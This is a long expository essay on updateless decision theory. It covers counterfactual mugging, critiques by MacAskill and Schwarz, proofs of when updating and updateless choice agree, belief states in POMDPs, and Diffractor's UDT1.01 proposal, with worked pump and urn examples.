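A procedure could score badly on a problem of this kind because the problem includes false beliefs and the procedure acts on them. Demski therefore looks for a condition the beliefs should meet, which he calls calibration, and considers two versions of it.

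Observation calibration requires each call to S to include an observation, and the beliefs supplied to match the true probabilities given that observation. Given heads, the probability of heads is 1, so S may be certain of heads. But the condition allows a predictor to call S with an observation that is false in the world where the call takes place, so S's answer can also determine what happens on tails. To get the highest average score, S has to pay despite its certainty, as UDT recommends.

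Subjective-state calibration instead requires the beliefs given to the procedure to match how often things are true across all the runs in which it receives those beliefs. In counterfactual mugging with a simulating predictor, S receives the "heads" input in every run, but the coin lands heads in only half of them. The problem therefore may not stipulate that S is certain of heads. S can be told only that the coin appears to have landed heads, and it should give heads a probability of one half. An updating agent that treats its answer as settling both the real call and the simulated one then finds that paying is worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100, so it pays without being updateless.

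Demski prefers observation calibration because it allows for powerful predictors who imagine an agent seeing something that never happens. The other condition also requires taking a side on self-locating belief, which he counts against it. But he says he could come to accept that the two conditions can express the same problems. If they can, his argument for UDT over updating would be much weaker, since a designer could restate the problems to give an updating agent the information it needs.

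The design stance gives a reason to set some problems aside. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent is told that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. A CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so in a population of such agents, smoking isn't evidence of the lesion. The agent can't both know how it chooses and believe the statistics apply to it. Transparent Newcomb doesn't have this difficulty, because the demon can predict what any procedure would do on seeing a full box and then fill the boxes accordingly.

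Demski also concedes an advantage to CDT and EDT. They need only an agent's beliefs and options when it acts, plus some causal information for CDT. UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. UDT defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but not a single procedure that is best for all of them.

### The best policy and the right act

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the highest utility. An agent that has seen heads and still pays Omega violates this principle.

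MacAskill illustrates the violation with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did. FDT, the close relative of UDT that MacAskill is criticising, recommends taking the left box.

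Judged by the prior probabilities, someone who would take the left box even on seeing the bomb almost never sees one and saves $100, while someone who would take the right box almost always has to pay. The left-box policy is better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Demski replies that this recommendation isn't bizarre, because the story itself specifies the probabilities of the other outcomes. Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty left box, a real bomb means the predictor made her rare mistake, and UDT also recommends the right box. MacAskill's objection depends on the version in which the simulation sees a bomb. In that version, UDT does recommend burning to death for the sake of a policy, and pointing to the prior doesn't make that easier to accept.

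One of MacAskill's objections rests on a misunderstanding. He imagines that he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He says that if he chooses by his prior, he will have to eat avocado. Demski replies that the policy "eat whichever you turn out to like" does better by the prior than "eat avocado regardless". An updateless agent therefore follows the first policy and orders hummus.

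MacAskill's larger proposal is to judge acts and agents separately. A follower of CDT can say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act and that it is still better to be the sort of person who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person one is. Demski understands the philosopher Daniel Herrmann to hold a similar view, that UDT is about which policy is best while CDT and EDT are about which act is best, so it is unsurprising that UDT gives different answers from the other two.

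Cole Wyeth's *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* distinguishes between theories of the best acts (action theory), the best policies (policy theory), and the best agents to build (agent theory). The sequel, *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* (2025), explains that policy theory allows for an environment that can read the agent's policy, while agent theory also accounts for limits on computation. Wyeth would design an agent to take one box in a universe full of Omegas offering Newcomb's problem, but would take both boxes himself if he knew he wasn't in a simulation.

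Accepting this division means granting much of the case for UDT to a designer, who is choosing what to build, but it doesn't mean endorsing UDT. MacAskill expects a good answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on particular facts about the world and the machine's computing power. Wyeth would start with the simplifying assumptions of action theory, which he expects to hold most of the time, and correct them where they fail. Showing that UDT handles the strange cases correctly doesn't answer their doubts about how often those cases will arise.

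Demski himself replies to the division by arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose. A theory of right action that requires an agent, after heads, to undo what it wanted before the toss sets the parts of that agent against each other. MacAskill could answer that people often have reason to regret their earlier plans. But in counterfactual mugging, the agent's goal hasn't changed and it has found no mistake in the plan, so Demski's complaint has some force.

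### Doing well on average

Schwarz rejects the idea that doing well on average makes an act rational. Suppose an indiscretion would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he calls it insane to refuse. He argues that it is irrelevant that people who refuse are blackmailed less often, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In a comment of January 2019, he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better across a population. He proposes testing instead which theory gives better results over a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

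The words "however those problems came about" mark where Schwarz disagrees with Demski. Schwarz's test gives equal weight to a blackmailed refuser and a blackmailed payer, even if blackmailers hardly ever approach refusers. That is natural when advising someone who has already received a blackmail letter. But an engineer who ignored how often each design would receive such letters would leave out most of what the choice of design affects.

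The $1 example is also less damaging to UDT than it looks. Schwarz says the blackmailer is very reliable but can make mistakes. Suppose ruin costs $1 million and the blackmailer wrongly approaches one refuser in a thousand. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of $1,000, while a policy of paying costs at most $1. An updateless agent would therefore pay, and would refuse only if the blackmailer wrongly approached fewer than about one refuser in a million.

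Schwarz also suggests making a CDT agent resist blackmail by giving it different values. An agent with enough pride would rather expose the blackmailer than pay. Similarly, two prisoners who care about each other's sentences as much as their own will stay silent. This could be easier than building an updateless machine, though an AI that values retaliation would also value it in situations unrelated to blackmail. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, a situation he thinks practically never arises. To make it pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, the designer would have to make it value money it would have received if the coin had landed the other way, which comes close to making it updateless.

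### Commitments and other branches

The title of *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests another reading, that updateless agents keep commitments. This fits a person who promised in advance to pay Omega. But the agent in Nesov's story never had the chance to promise anything, so it would have to keep a commitment it never made but would have made if given the chance. An AI switched on after the toss has no earlier self. The nearest thing is its designer, whose reasons depend on what the designer knew when writing the code.

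Someone might also refuse to pay because she doesn't care what happens in a world that doesn't exist. A symmetric version of the mugging tests this attitude. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

In the symmetric version, the reward arrives in the branch the agent is actually in, so the case does not prove that agents should care about what they would have done in other branches. An EDT agent that has seen heads can regard paying as evidence that it would also have paid on tails, and so expect the $10,000. It can pay for that reason and still refuse in the original version, whereas a CDT agent refuses in both.

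Demski himself leaves room for an agent that refuses to pay in the original problem. He suggests, in an account he says he hasn't fully worked out, that an agent may be unsure what it cares about, and that the coin toss may partly settle this. Such an agent wants money in whichever world turns out to be real, and after heads it no longer shares a goal with the self that would have seen tails, so it can refuse Omega without working against itself. But a designer who only wants the highest expected balance before the toss has no use for such an AI, because it will have $100, while an AI that pays could expect $5,050.

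## When does updating first lead to the same choice?

An updating agent and an updateless agent act the same way in the cold store but differently in counterfactual mugging. A short proof shows why. If its assumptions hold, a machine can update on what it observes, choose the best act according to its posterior, and still carry out the policy that was best according to its prior.

### One observation and one act

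Let w be a world, meaning everything relevant that the agent's act can't change, such as whether a compressor has a fault. The agent receives one observation x and responds with an act. A policy f assigns an act f(x) to each possible x. In general, its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ P(w, x | f) U(w, x, f),

where the sum runs over every combination of world and observation. The policy appears twice on the right because it could affect how probable a combination is and also how much it is worth.

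Now assume that the policy affects neither which world is actual nor what the agent observes in it, so that P(w, x | f) is just P(w, x). Assume also that the payoff depends only on the world and on the act the agent takes at the observation it receives there, so that U(w, x, f) is just U(w, f(x)). Finally, assume that the agent acts only once in each world. Since P(w, x) equals P(x) × P(w | x), the terms can be grouped by observation:

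EU(f) = Σ P(x) E[U | x, f(x)].

This sum is over observations only. E[U | x, a] is the expected utility of act a under the posterior, and it equals the sum over worlds w of P(w | x) U(w, a).

The act chosen for one observation now appears in only one term. A policy can combine any act at one observation with any act at another, so the total is largest when each term is as large as possible. An updating agent maximizes the term for the observation it receives.

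Conversely, an ex ante optimal policy must prescribe an act with the highest posterior expected utility at every observation with a probability above zero. Suppose a policy prescribes one act at x, but another act has higher posterior expected utility. Switching to the better act leaves the terms for other observations unchanged and raises the policy's expected utility by P(x) times the difference. If an observation has probability zero, switching acts there doesn't change the policy's expected utility, so the prior gives no reason to prefer any act. The posterior gives no reason either, because computing it would mean dividing by zero.

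Statisticians state this result in terms of losses. In *Theory of Statistical Inference*, Evans (2026) proves that a rule that minimises posterior expected loss for every possible data set also minimises prior expected loss. His version covers randomised rules and continuous data, with integrals in place of the sums.

### A pump with an alarm

Suppose a pump has the same fault and alarm rates as the cold store. It has a 10% chance of a fault, and its alarm sounds 90% of the time when there is a fault and 20% of the time when there isn't. A repair costs $20, and an ignored fault costs $100.

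After an alarm, the posterior probability of a fault is 1/3. Waiting has an expected cost of $33.33, so an updating program pays $20 for the repair. After a quiet night, the posterior is 1/73 and waiting has an expected cost of $1.37, so the program waits.

An updateless program compares policies by the prior:

| Policy | Cost from alarm nights | Cost from quiet nights | Expected cost per night |
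|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only after an alarm | $5.40 | $1.00 | $6.40 |
| Never repair | $9.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Always repair | $5.40 | $14.60 | $20.00 |
| Repair only after a quiet night | $9.00 | $14.60 | $23.60 |

Both programs repair only after an alarm. The two middle columns show why. Each contains only two different numbers, because the cost from alarm nights depends only on what the program does after an alarm, and likewise for quiet nights. Comparing $5.40 with $9.00 for alarm nights, and $1.00 with $14.60 for quiet nights, is therefore enough to find the best of the four policies. With thirty possible observations and two acts, thirty comparisons would be enough to find the best of more than a billion policies.

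As in the cold store, the program doesn't need to divide by P(x), because dividing two costs by the same positive number doesn't change which is smaller. It can weight the costs by the joint probabilities, 0.09 for an alarm with a fault and 0.18 for an alarm without one, even though these don't add up to 1. But it must weight every cost, including one that is certain. If a programmer multiplied the $100 loss by 0.09 but left the repair at $20, the program would compare $9 with $20 and wrongly wait.

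Dividing still has practical advantages. If the nights are independent, the joint probability of everything the program has observed shrinks by about 44% on a typical night. After about 1,300 nights, or three and a half years, it would be too small for the usual 64-bit number format, and the computer would round it to zero. A posterior is also easier to use because the program can compare it directly with the threshold for repairing, which is cheaper whenever the probability of a fault is above $20/$100, or 0.2.

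### How accurate must the posterior be?

The same reasoning supports updating by conditioning rather than in some other way. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a proof he credits to Peter M. Brown. Suppose an agent will learn exactly one of several propositions and then take whichever act has the highest expected utility by its new probabilities. Brown's theorem is that no updating rule has a higher expected utility, by the probabilities the agent has before learning, than conditioning.

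Brown's theorem allows other ways of updating to do equally well, and in the pump example many do. A program that jumped to 90% confidence in a fault after every alarm would still repair the pump, as would one that rose only to 21%. Any program whose probability of a fault is above 20% after an alarm and below 20% after a quiet night fully meets the updateless standard. A machine that can only approximate its posteriors can therefore still make the right choices, but those choices are weak evidence that it computed its posteriors correctly.

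The exact probability matters if the program's task is to state it, as in the earlier example of the urn with five red and five white balls, which Dai calls "Return of Bayes" in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. If the program S gives a probability q that the next ball is red, its score changes by log₂ q if the ball is red and by log₂(1 − q) if it is white. A prediction of one half therefore always loses one point.

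The problem meets the proof's conditions, apart from having several steps. The draws don't depend on the predictions, and each prediction affects only the score for the next ball. S can therefore consider each history of draws separately. If the fraction of red among the remaining balls is p, the expected score for the next prediction is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Its slope as q changes is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p. The best prediction is therefore the conditional probability. If a quarter of the remaining balls are red, predicting one half loses one point, while predicting a quarter loses 0.81 points on average.

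Dai prints a sample run in which the first two balls are red, the next two white and the next three red. The predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Only white balls are left after that, so S predicts 0 three times and loses nothing more. Its final score is −7.98. This policy gets the same score whatever the order of the colours, because the probabilities S gave to the colours that came up multiply to the prior probability of the whole sequence. All 252 colour sequences are equally likely, so that probability is 1/252, and its base-2 logarithm is −7.98. A program that always predicted one half would score −10.

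Pettigrew also gives a version of the theorem, originally due to Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, for problems of this kind. The utility in these problems measures how good the probabilities themselves are. If each posterior's expected score, calculated using that posterior, is strictly better than that of any other set of probabilities, then conditioning is strictly better than every other updating rule. The logarithmic scoring rule has this property, so the ties in the pump example disappear.

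### Several steps and a perfect memory

Most machines act more than once, and an early act can affect what they observe later. The result still holds for a machine that remembers all its observations and acts, as long as it works backwards from the last decision.

Suppose the pump program can pay $3 for a test that always shows whether there is a fault. After the test, it should repair if there is a fault and wait if there isn't. Given those choices, testing after an alarm has an expected cost of $3 plus one third of $20, or $9.67. This is less than the $20 for an immediate repair or the $33.33 for waiting. After a quiet night, testing has an expected cost of $3.27 and waiting still costs $1.37. The program should therefore test after an alarm and wait after a quiet night, at an expected cost of $3.61 by the prior. Comparing all 36 complete policies by the prior, counting every possible response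 to the test, gives the same answer.

A machine with a perfect memory can update its probabilities without considering its policy, because its record includes its own acts. In a given world, the probability of a series of observations is the product of the probabilities of each observation, given the acts before it. Once those acts are in the record, the policy that chose them doesn't affect the product. If the machine has forgotten whether it repaired the pump yesterday, it must estimate the probability that it did, which depends on its policy.

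*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains a general version of this result. It defines an ideal agent in two ways. By the first definition, the agent has a prior over environments and adopts the complete policy with the highest expected total reward. By the second, it calculates the value V of each history h of acts and observations as follows:

V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) [r(o) + V(h, a, o)].

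Here o is the next observation and r(o) is the reward that comes with it. After the last step, V is zero. The agent always takes the act that gives the maximum. The first definition is updateless and the second uses a posterior at every step, but the two agents provably take the same acts in environments where each input to the agent depends only on what the agent has already output. This condition excludes Omega, whose payment can depend on an output the agent never produces.

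The agent must also judge its acts by the same goal throughout. The two definitions agree if it adds up rewards until a fixed final step. If it instead always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, the final step keeps moving, and the policy that looks best at one step may no longer look best at the next. The agent then abandons its plan because its goal has shifted, even if it updates correctly.

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* makes a similar claim for games that contain only chance events and one player who doesn't forget. Such a player can update and then work backwards from the end. AlephNeil adds that if utility is a sum of amounts earned at each move, the player can solve each move independently. This is true of the urn, where no prediction affects a later draw, but not in general. For example, the test costs the pump program $3 and earns nothing by itself,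 so a program that considered that move alone would never run it.

A further complication arises if the prior isn't a proper probability distribution. Some theoretical models use world-programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a step-by-step agent can then get an arbitrarily small fraction of another policy's reward. Suppose one act earns a large reward just before the world-program stops, while another earns almost nothing and lets it continue. If the agent counts rewards only along histories that never stop, it gives the first act no credit. The paper shows that the failure lies in how the agent adds up rewards, and that it can occur without any predictor.

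### What the machine has to remember

A program that stores every observation has to consult a list that keeps growing. After thirty readings from the pump's alarm, that list could be any one of more than a billion. The program can usually replace the list with its posterior.

Engineers model these problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The world has a state that the agent can't see directly, such as the condition of a pump. The chances of the next state and the next observation depend only on the present state and the agent's act. The agent's belief state is its posterior over the possible states, given everything it has observed and done.

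Suppose a fault in the pump now lasts until someone repairs it, and a working pump has a one in ten chance of failing before each new reading. The first alarm raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to one third. If the program waits, the probability before the next reading is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.1), or 0.4. A second alarm raises it to 0.75, while a quiet reading lowers it to 1/13. If the program instead repairs the pump after the first alarm, the probability before the next reading is 0.1 again. At each step, the program needs only its last probability, its last act and the new reading to calculate the new probability.

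*The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a LessWrong post, gives the general formula. If B(w) is the old belief, a is the last act and o is the new observation, the new belief in state w′ is proportional to

P(o | w′) Σ P(w′ | w, a) B(w),

where the sum runs over the old states w. The formula first allows for changes in the world and then for the new observation. A reader pointed out that the agent can't get the probabilities in this formula from its observations alone. The post's author replied that a designer can build them in, in the same way that engineers write software for a Mars rover knowing the strength of gravity there. Updating therefore still depends on a prior, including a prior about how the world changes.

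The belief state is a "sufficient statistic", a summary that keeps everything relevant to the task. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that an agent that knows only its belief state can do as well as one that acts optimally on its full history. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) traces this use of belief states to work by Åström in 1965.

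According to *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024), any such summary, together with a proposed act, must predict both the immediate reward and the summary's next value as accurately as the full history would. If a summary meets both conditions, as the belief state does, some policy that uses only that summary is as good as the best policy that uses the full history.

A program that stores only the latest reading generally doesn't pass. In the pump example, if the program has waited throughout, the probability of a fault is 75% after two alarms in a row and 36% after a quiet reading followed by an alarm. A program that stores only "alarm" can't distinguish these two cases, so it can't predict its costs as well as it could with the full history.

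This result gives an updateless designer a reason to build a machine that updates. In an ordinary POMDP, the policy that is best according to the prior can depend only on the current posterior, and a rule like that is much smaller than a table with an entry for every history. But the result doesn't show that the machine must compute posteriors. Sinha and Mahajan note that some control problems have simpler summaries that work equally well. In the urn, S needs only the numbers of red and white balls left. There are 35 possible pairs of these numbers before a draw, compared with 671 possible histories.

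### Two reasons to update

Economists usually argue that an agent should update because doing so carries out the plan it judged best beforehand. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayesian updating when an agent maximises expected utility. Brown's theorem has the same basis, since it evaluates rules for updating by the probabilities the agent has before it learns anything.

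A second principle that supports updating is what economists call consequentialism, which isn't the moral theory of that name. As Galanis defines it, an agent's preferences after an observation must not depend on its past actions, on payoffs it has missed, or on events that didn't happen. An agent that satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism can plan by working backwards. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from axioms about preferences, and proves how they relate to dynamic consistency.

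An agent that maximises expected utility can satisfy both principles in the pump example. Galanis warns that other kinds of agent may be unable to, including those sensitive to ambiguity. For example, an agent might have several priors and judge each option by the least favourable of them.

In counterfactual mugging, even an expected-utility maximiser must choose between dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to pay Omega, as it would have planned to do, while consequentialism requires it to ignore the prize it would have won on tails, and so to refuse. Someone who updates only because updating carries out the best plan has no reason to update here. MacAskill could reply that consequentialism was always the better reason to update, since it is close to his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. The equivalence proof can't settle this disagreement, because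 the two principles conflict only where its assumptions fail.

### Where the proof breaks down

The proof can fail when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that, in the original pump example without the test, repairs interrupt a neighbouring factory's water supply. The factory's owner can read the program's code and pays $10 on every quiet night if the program would wait after an alarm. These payments average $7.30 a night, which reduces the expected cost of "never repair" to $2.70. "Repair only after an alarm" still has an expected cost of $6.40. After an alarm, however, there will be no payment that night whatever the program does, so an updating program compares the $20 cost of repairing with the $33.33 expected cost of waiting, and repairs.

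If the factory's owner paid less than about $4.93, repairing only after an alarm would still be the best policy, and the updating program would follow it. The proof's assumptions guarantee that the two methods make the same choice, but the methods can also agree without them.

The proof also fails if the agent's policy affects what it observes. Suppose there is no factory, but a dishonest repair firm has read the program's code. If the program would repair after an alarm, the firm sets off false alarms, so the alarm sounds on half of the nights without a fault. "Repair only after an alarm" now costs $11.80 on average, and "never repair", at $10, is the cheapest of the four policies.

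An updating program can't settle on that policy. If it expects to wait after alarms, it knows that the firm has no reason to interfere. An alarm then means a one in three chance of a fault, so repairing looks better. If it expects to repair, an alarm means only a one in six chance of a fault, and waiting looks better, at $16.67. The program needs a posterior to choose an act, but the posterior depends on which act it would choose. The blackmailer who releases a virus only against an AI that would pay creates the same kind of dependence.

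The remaining assumption is that the agent acts once in each world, or can at least tell its decisions apart. This assumption fails if the same program receives the same input twice. Suppose a valve opens only if the program answers A the first time and B the second, and the program can't remember whether it has already answered. The valve never opens if the program always gives the same answer, but it opens a quarter of the time if the program tosses a fair coin for each answer.

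An agent with perfect memory can't beat the best fixed policy by tossing a coin, because a randomised policy is then equivalent to choosing a fixed policy at random, and an average can't exceed the best of its parts. Sinha and Mahajan point out that this no longer holds when an agent's memory is limited, and that a rule that changes over time may then do better than one that doesn't. A clock would let the valve program answer A and then B, and succeed every time. Without a clock, an updating program would need the probability that the current call is its first, which the formula for P(w | x) doesn't provide because both calls take place in the same world.

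## How could a real machine approximate updateless choice?

Suppose the pump program reads its alarm every night and chooses between two acts after each reading. Over ten nights it could receive 2,046 different series of readings, so it has 2^2046 policies, or about 10^616, which is too many for any computer to score. An eleventh night would roughly square that number. Proposals for approximating the best policy range from searches that never compute a posterior to agents that condition on everything they observe.

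### Searching at random

The crudest method is to score random functions from histories to predictions and keep the best one. Dai suggests this for the urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory* and expects the result to come close to the correct predictions.

This is optimistic for ten balls. The urn has 671 possible histories before a draw. If the program picks each prediction uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a given prediction has at most a one in five chance of falling within 0.1 of the correct one. The chance that all 671 do so is less than one in 10^469. A function can score well without being that accurate everywhere, since many histories are rare, but random functions score about −14.4 on average, compared with −10 for always predicting one half and −7.98 for the best policy.

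The program would do far better to start with every prediction at one half and improve them one at a time. If it tried 101 values for each, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, it would need only 67,771 trials. This works because no prediction in the urn problem affects another's score, which is also why updating first gives the right answer there.

The same shortcut can fail in the coin game, where mismatched answers earn nothing. A search that starts from "always $10" gets stuck there, as UDT 1.0 can, because changing only one answer lowers the payoff.

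A real program would also have to estimate the scores. Suppose the cold-store program simulates 100 nights each of "follow the alarm" and "always wait". The second policy actually costs $27 more a night, but it would look cheaper about 7% of the time, because a few lucky nights without a fault save so much. Longer simulations reduce this error but help less with rare events. If the prior gives a meeting with Omega a probability of one in a million, a few thousand simulated runs will almost certainly contain no such meeting, and the program will have no basis for choosing between answers to Omega.

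### Acting on the best policy so far

A machine can act on the best policy it has found so far and continue searching whenever it has time. Suppose its designer starts it with the policy an updating agent would follow, and it replaces that policy only with ones that have a higher expected value under the prior. Then every policy it adopts does at least as well as updating by that measure. In counterfactual mugging, it would start with "refuse", which has an expected value of $100, and switch to "pay", which has an expected value of $5,050, once it found that policy.

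However, a machine that switches policies may end up following none of them. Suppose that in the coin game it starts with "always $10" and later finds "always $20". The coin lands heads and the real call comes early in the search, so the machine answers "$10". The organiser's simulation of tails gives it longer to think, so there it answers "$20". It gets nothing, though following either policy consistently would have paid. The machine's real policy is the whole search, including how long it runs, because that is what the organiser simulated. A designer could avoid this problem by giving every call the same amount of computing time and the same random numbers, and by keeping the input out of the search.

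The machine must also keep scoring policies by its prior after observing something. If it saw heads and then rescored "pay" by its posterior, it would go back to refusing. So it can't save memory by overwriting its prior with its latest belief, as the pump program did.

### A posterior with a correction

As Nesov points out, an updateless machine needs as much knowledge of the world as any other agent but uses it at a different stage. An updating agent uses its knowledge before it compares acts. We can picture an updateless agent using it afterwards, to find the part of its strategy that applies to the present situation. A delivery robot with the policy "take the shortest open road" still has to find out which roads are open. Nesov adds that an efficient program would need this knowledge from the start, because updatelessness is a principle for designing a decision algorithm, not for executing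 one.

A program that has heard the alarm can therefore concentrate on the entry for "alarm". Suppose it observes x and holds the rest of its policy fixed. It can score each act a as

P(x) E[U | x, a] + P(not x) E[U | not x, and a chosen at x].

The first term is the prior probability of x times the posterior expected utility of a, which an updating agent also computes. The second term covers the situations in which x doesn't occur, supposing the agent would do a if x occurred. When the second term is the same for every act, the machine can drop it and choose by posterior expected utility alone. In the cold store, the second term is an expected cost of $6 whether the program would call or wait after an alarm.

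In counterfactual mugging, the second term decides the matter. With the balances from Dai's program and x as "heads", the scores are:

| Answer to "heads" | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × $0 | ½ × $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | ½ × $100 | ½ × $100 | $100 |

An engineer could add this to a machine that already chooses by its posterior. Dividing both terms by P(x) gives the usual posterior expected utility plus a correction, which is the expected utility when x is not observed multiplied by the odds against x. In the pump example, the factory owner pays the program $10 on every quiet night if it would wait after an alarm. The odds against an alarm are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, so the payments reduce the expected cost of waiting from $33.33 by $27.04, to $6.30. The program waits because a repair costs more, at $20.

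The odds also magnify errors. If an observation had a prior probability of one in a million, an error of one cent in the expected utility elsewhere would change the corrected value by about $10,000. Almost everything a machine with a camera sees is at least that improbable in full detail. Such a machine would need either extremely accurate estimates of how its answers affect other situations or good reason to treat most of those effects as exactly zero.

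The formula needs one change if the agent's answer at x affects how likely x is. P(x) then becomes the probability of x if the agent would do a there, and the machine has to compute it separately for each act. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is an example. Let x be seeing the million, let the demon be right 99% of the time, and suppose the agent takes both boxes if the right one is empty:

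| Act on seeing the million | Probability of seeing it | Payoff if it is there | Payoff if it isn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the right box only | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The payoff without the million is $1,000 in both rows, so an agent that compared only those payoffs would find nothing to correct. The difference comes from the probabilities. The machine also can no longer divide by P(x), because P(x) differs between the two acts.

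Like a search that changes one entry at a time, the correction can leave the machine stuck at $10 in the coin game. Scoring changes to several entries together could prevent this, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The machine also has to detect the predictor. If it doesn't detect that Omega is simulating it, it will set the correction to zero and refuse to pay.

### Leaving some choices until later

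In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024), a pseudonymous researcher on the Alignment Forum, tried to adapt UDT to machines with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten posts and meant to give the algorithm in the eighth, but the index lists only five, so only an outline of the design exists.

The series starts from a difficulty with policies in general. The cold-store program's policy has an entry for "alarm", but to fill it in, the program must first calculate other information, such as estimates of the cost of spoiled food or of what a blackmailer would do in response. These estimates affect its choice as much as the alarm does, yet the policy has no entries for them. The series calls the alarm a *plannable* observation and the estimates *unplanned* ones. A designer could add entries for the results of calculations, but that would make the table much larger, and filling in the new entries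 would take further calculations.

It is usually better to choose after more information arrives. In the cold store, following the alarm saves $27 a night compared with always waiting. A policy keeps this gain for observations that can be planned for, because it can assign different acts to different readings. If the program also fixed its response before making any estimates, it would lose any benefit from them.

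*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, gives two exceptions to this rule. First, an opponent may be able to see a commitment the agent makes now but be too simple to predict what the agent would decide later. For example, a blackmailer might be able to read a published rule but not simulate the machine. Second, the agent may expect its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable way.

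UDT1.01 therefore leaves most of the decision to the later agent, while making it use earlier beliefs about some of the effects of its act:

| Effect of the act | Beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On the future | Its present beliefs |
| On something in the past, such as whether a predictor put it in this situation | Those of the earlier self that expected this decision to affect it |
| On other branches, such as Omega's payment on tails | Those of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch would be real |

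A further term allows for the exceptions, where an early commitment has some power of its own that the later agent would ignore.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads uses its present beliefs to judge what losing $100 would do. To judge the payment on tails, it uses the beliefs it held just before it learned the result, when it gave tails a probability of one half. Its beliefs from after the toss wouldn't help, because by then it regards the payment as settled. Much earlier selves would have preferred to leave the decision to someone better informed. A self that saw tails cannot commit the one that saw heads, even if there is a fact about what the tails self would believe.

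The agent uses its earlier beliefs as weights in a sum, so they don't determine its choice on their own. Suppose that after heads it unexpectedly learns that it needs the $100 tonight to prevent $12,000 of damage. With each branch weighted by one half, paying gains $5,000 on tails and loses at least $6,000 on heads, so the agent refuses. An agent that had fixed "pay" in a table before learning this would have paid anyway. If the agent expects to meet predictors rarely, the first row of the table will probably cover most of its decisions, and it will mostly behave like an updating agent.

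### How UDT1.01 picks an act

To avoid comparing whole policies, the agent considers a small change. It works out which act it should take slightly more often than it expects to, and then takes that act. The series illustrates this with a game in which the agent can accept a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The agent wins if the monster is unprepared, but the probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability that the agent fights. If the agent fights with probability p, its expected payoff is

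0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 0.5625. An agent that expects to fight less than a quarter of the time calculates that fighting more often would help, so it fights. If it expects to fight more than a quarter of the time, it takes the safe option. As long as its predictions of its own behaviour are good, they should settle near one quarter, and it will fight about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin. The method climbs towards a nearby peak, though, and in the coin game it can still stop at $10.

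The agent also needs less information. In the ten-night pump example, suppose the probability of each reading changes linearly with the probability that the agent takes a given act elsewhere. Describing how every act at every history affects every other history then takes about 8 million numbers, a tiny fraction of the number of policies. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* proposes recording only how each act affects overall expected utility, which requires even less information. For example, a machine may have learned that refusing to reveal secrets generally turns out well without knowing in which situations it helps.

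This reduces the 8 million numbers to about 4,000, but over thirty nights the machine would still need more than 4 billion. Grouping similar situations together could reduce this further, but Diffractor didn't know a principled way to do that. Diffractor also couldn't yet supply the algorithm with beliefs from a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. The series claims to prove that, at any plannable observation, mixing a little UDT1.01 into the agent's behaviour does at least as well as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The proof requires assumptions that Diffractor found worryingly strong, and because it covers only small changes, a very different policy could still do much better.

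### Carrying the value of other branches

In the search for a cheaper algorithm, Diffractor drew on a rule that lets an agent update and still keep to its plan. It comes from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian framework, on which Diffractor has also written a series. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and picks the policy with the best worst case. Each environment may contain chance events of its own, but it reacts only to what the agent does, never to what the agent would have done. The score of a policy f is

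min over e of E[U | f, e],

where e ranges over the environments in the set. The worst environment for one policy may not be the worst for another, and this lets the agent represent some problems in which a predictor responds to its policy.

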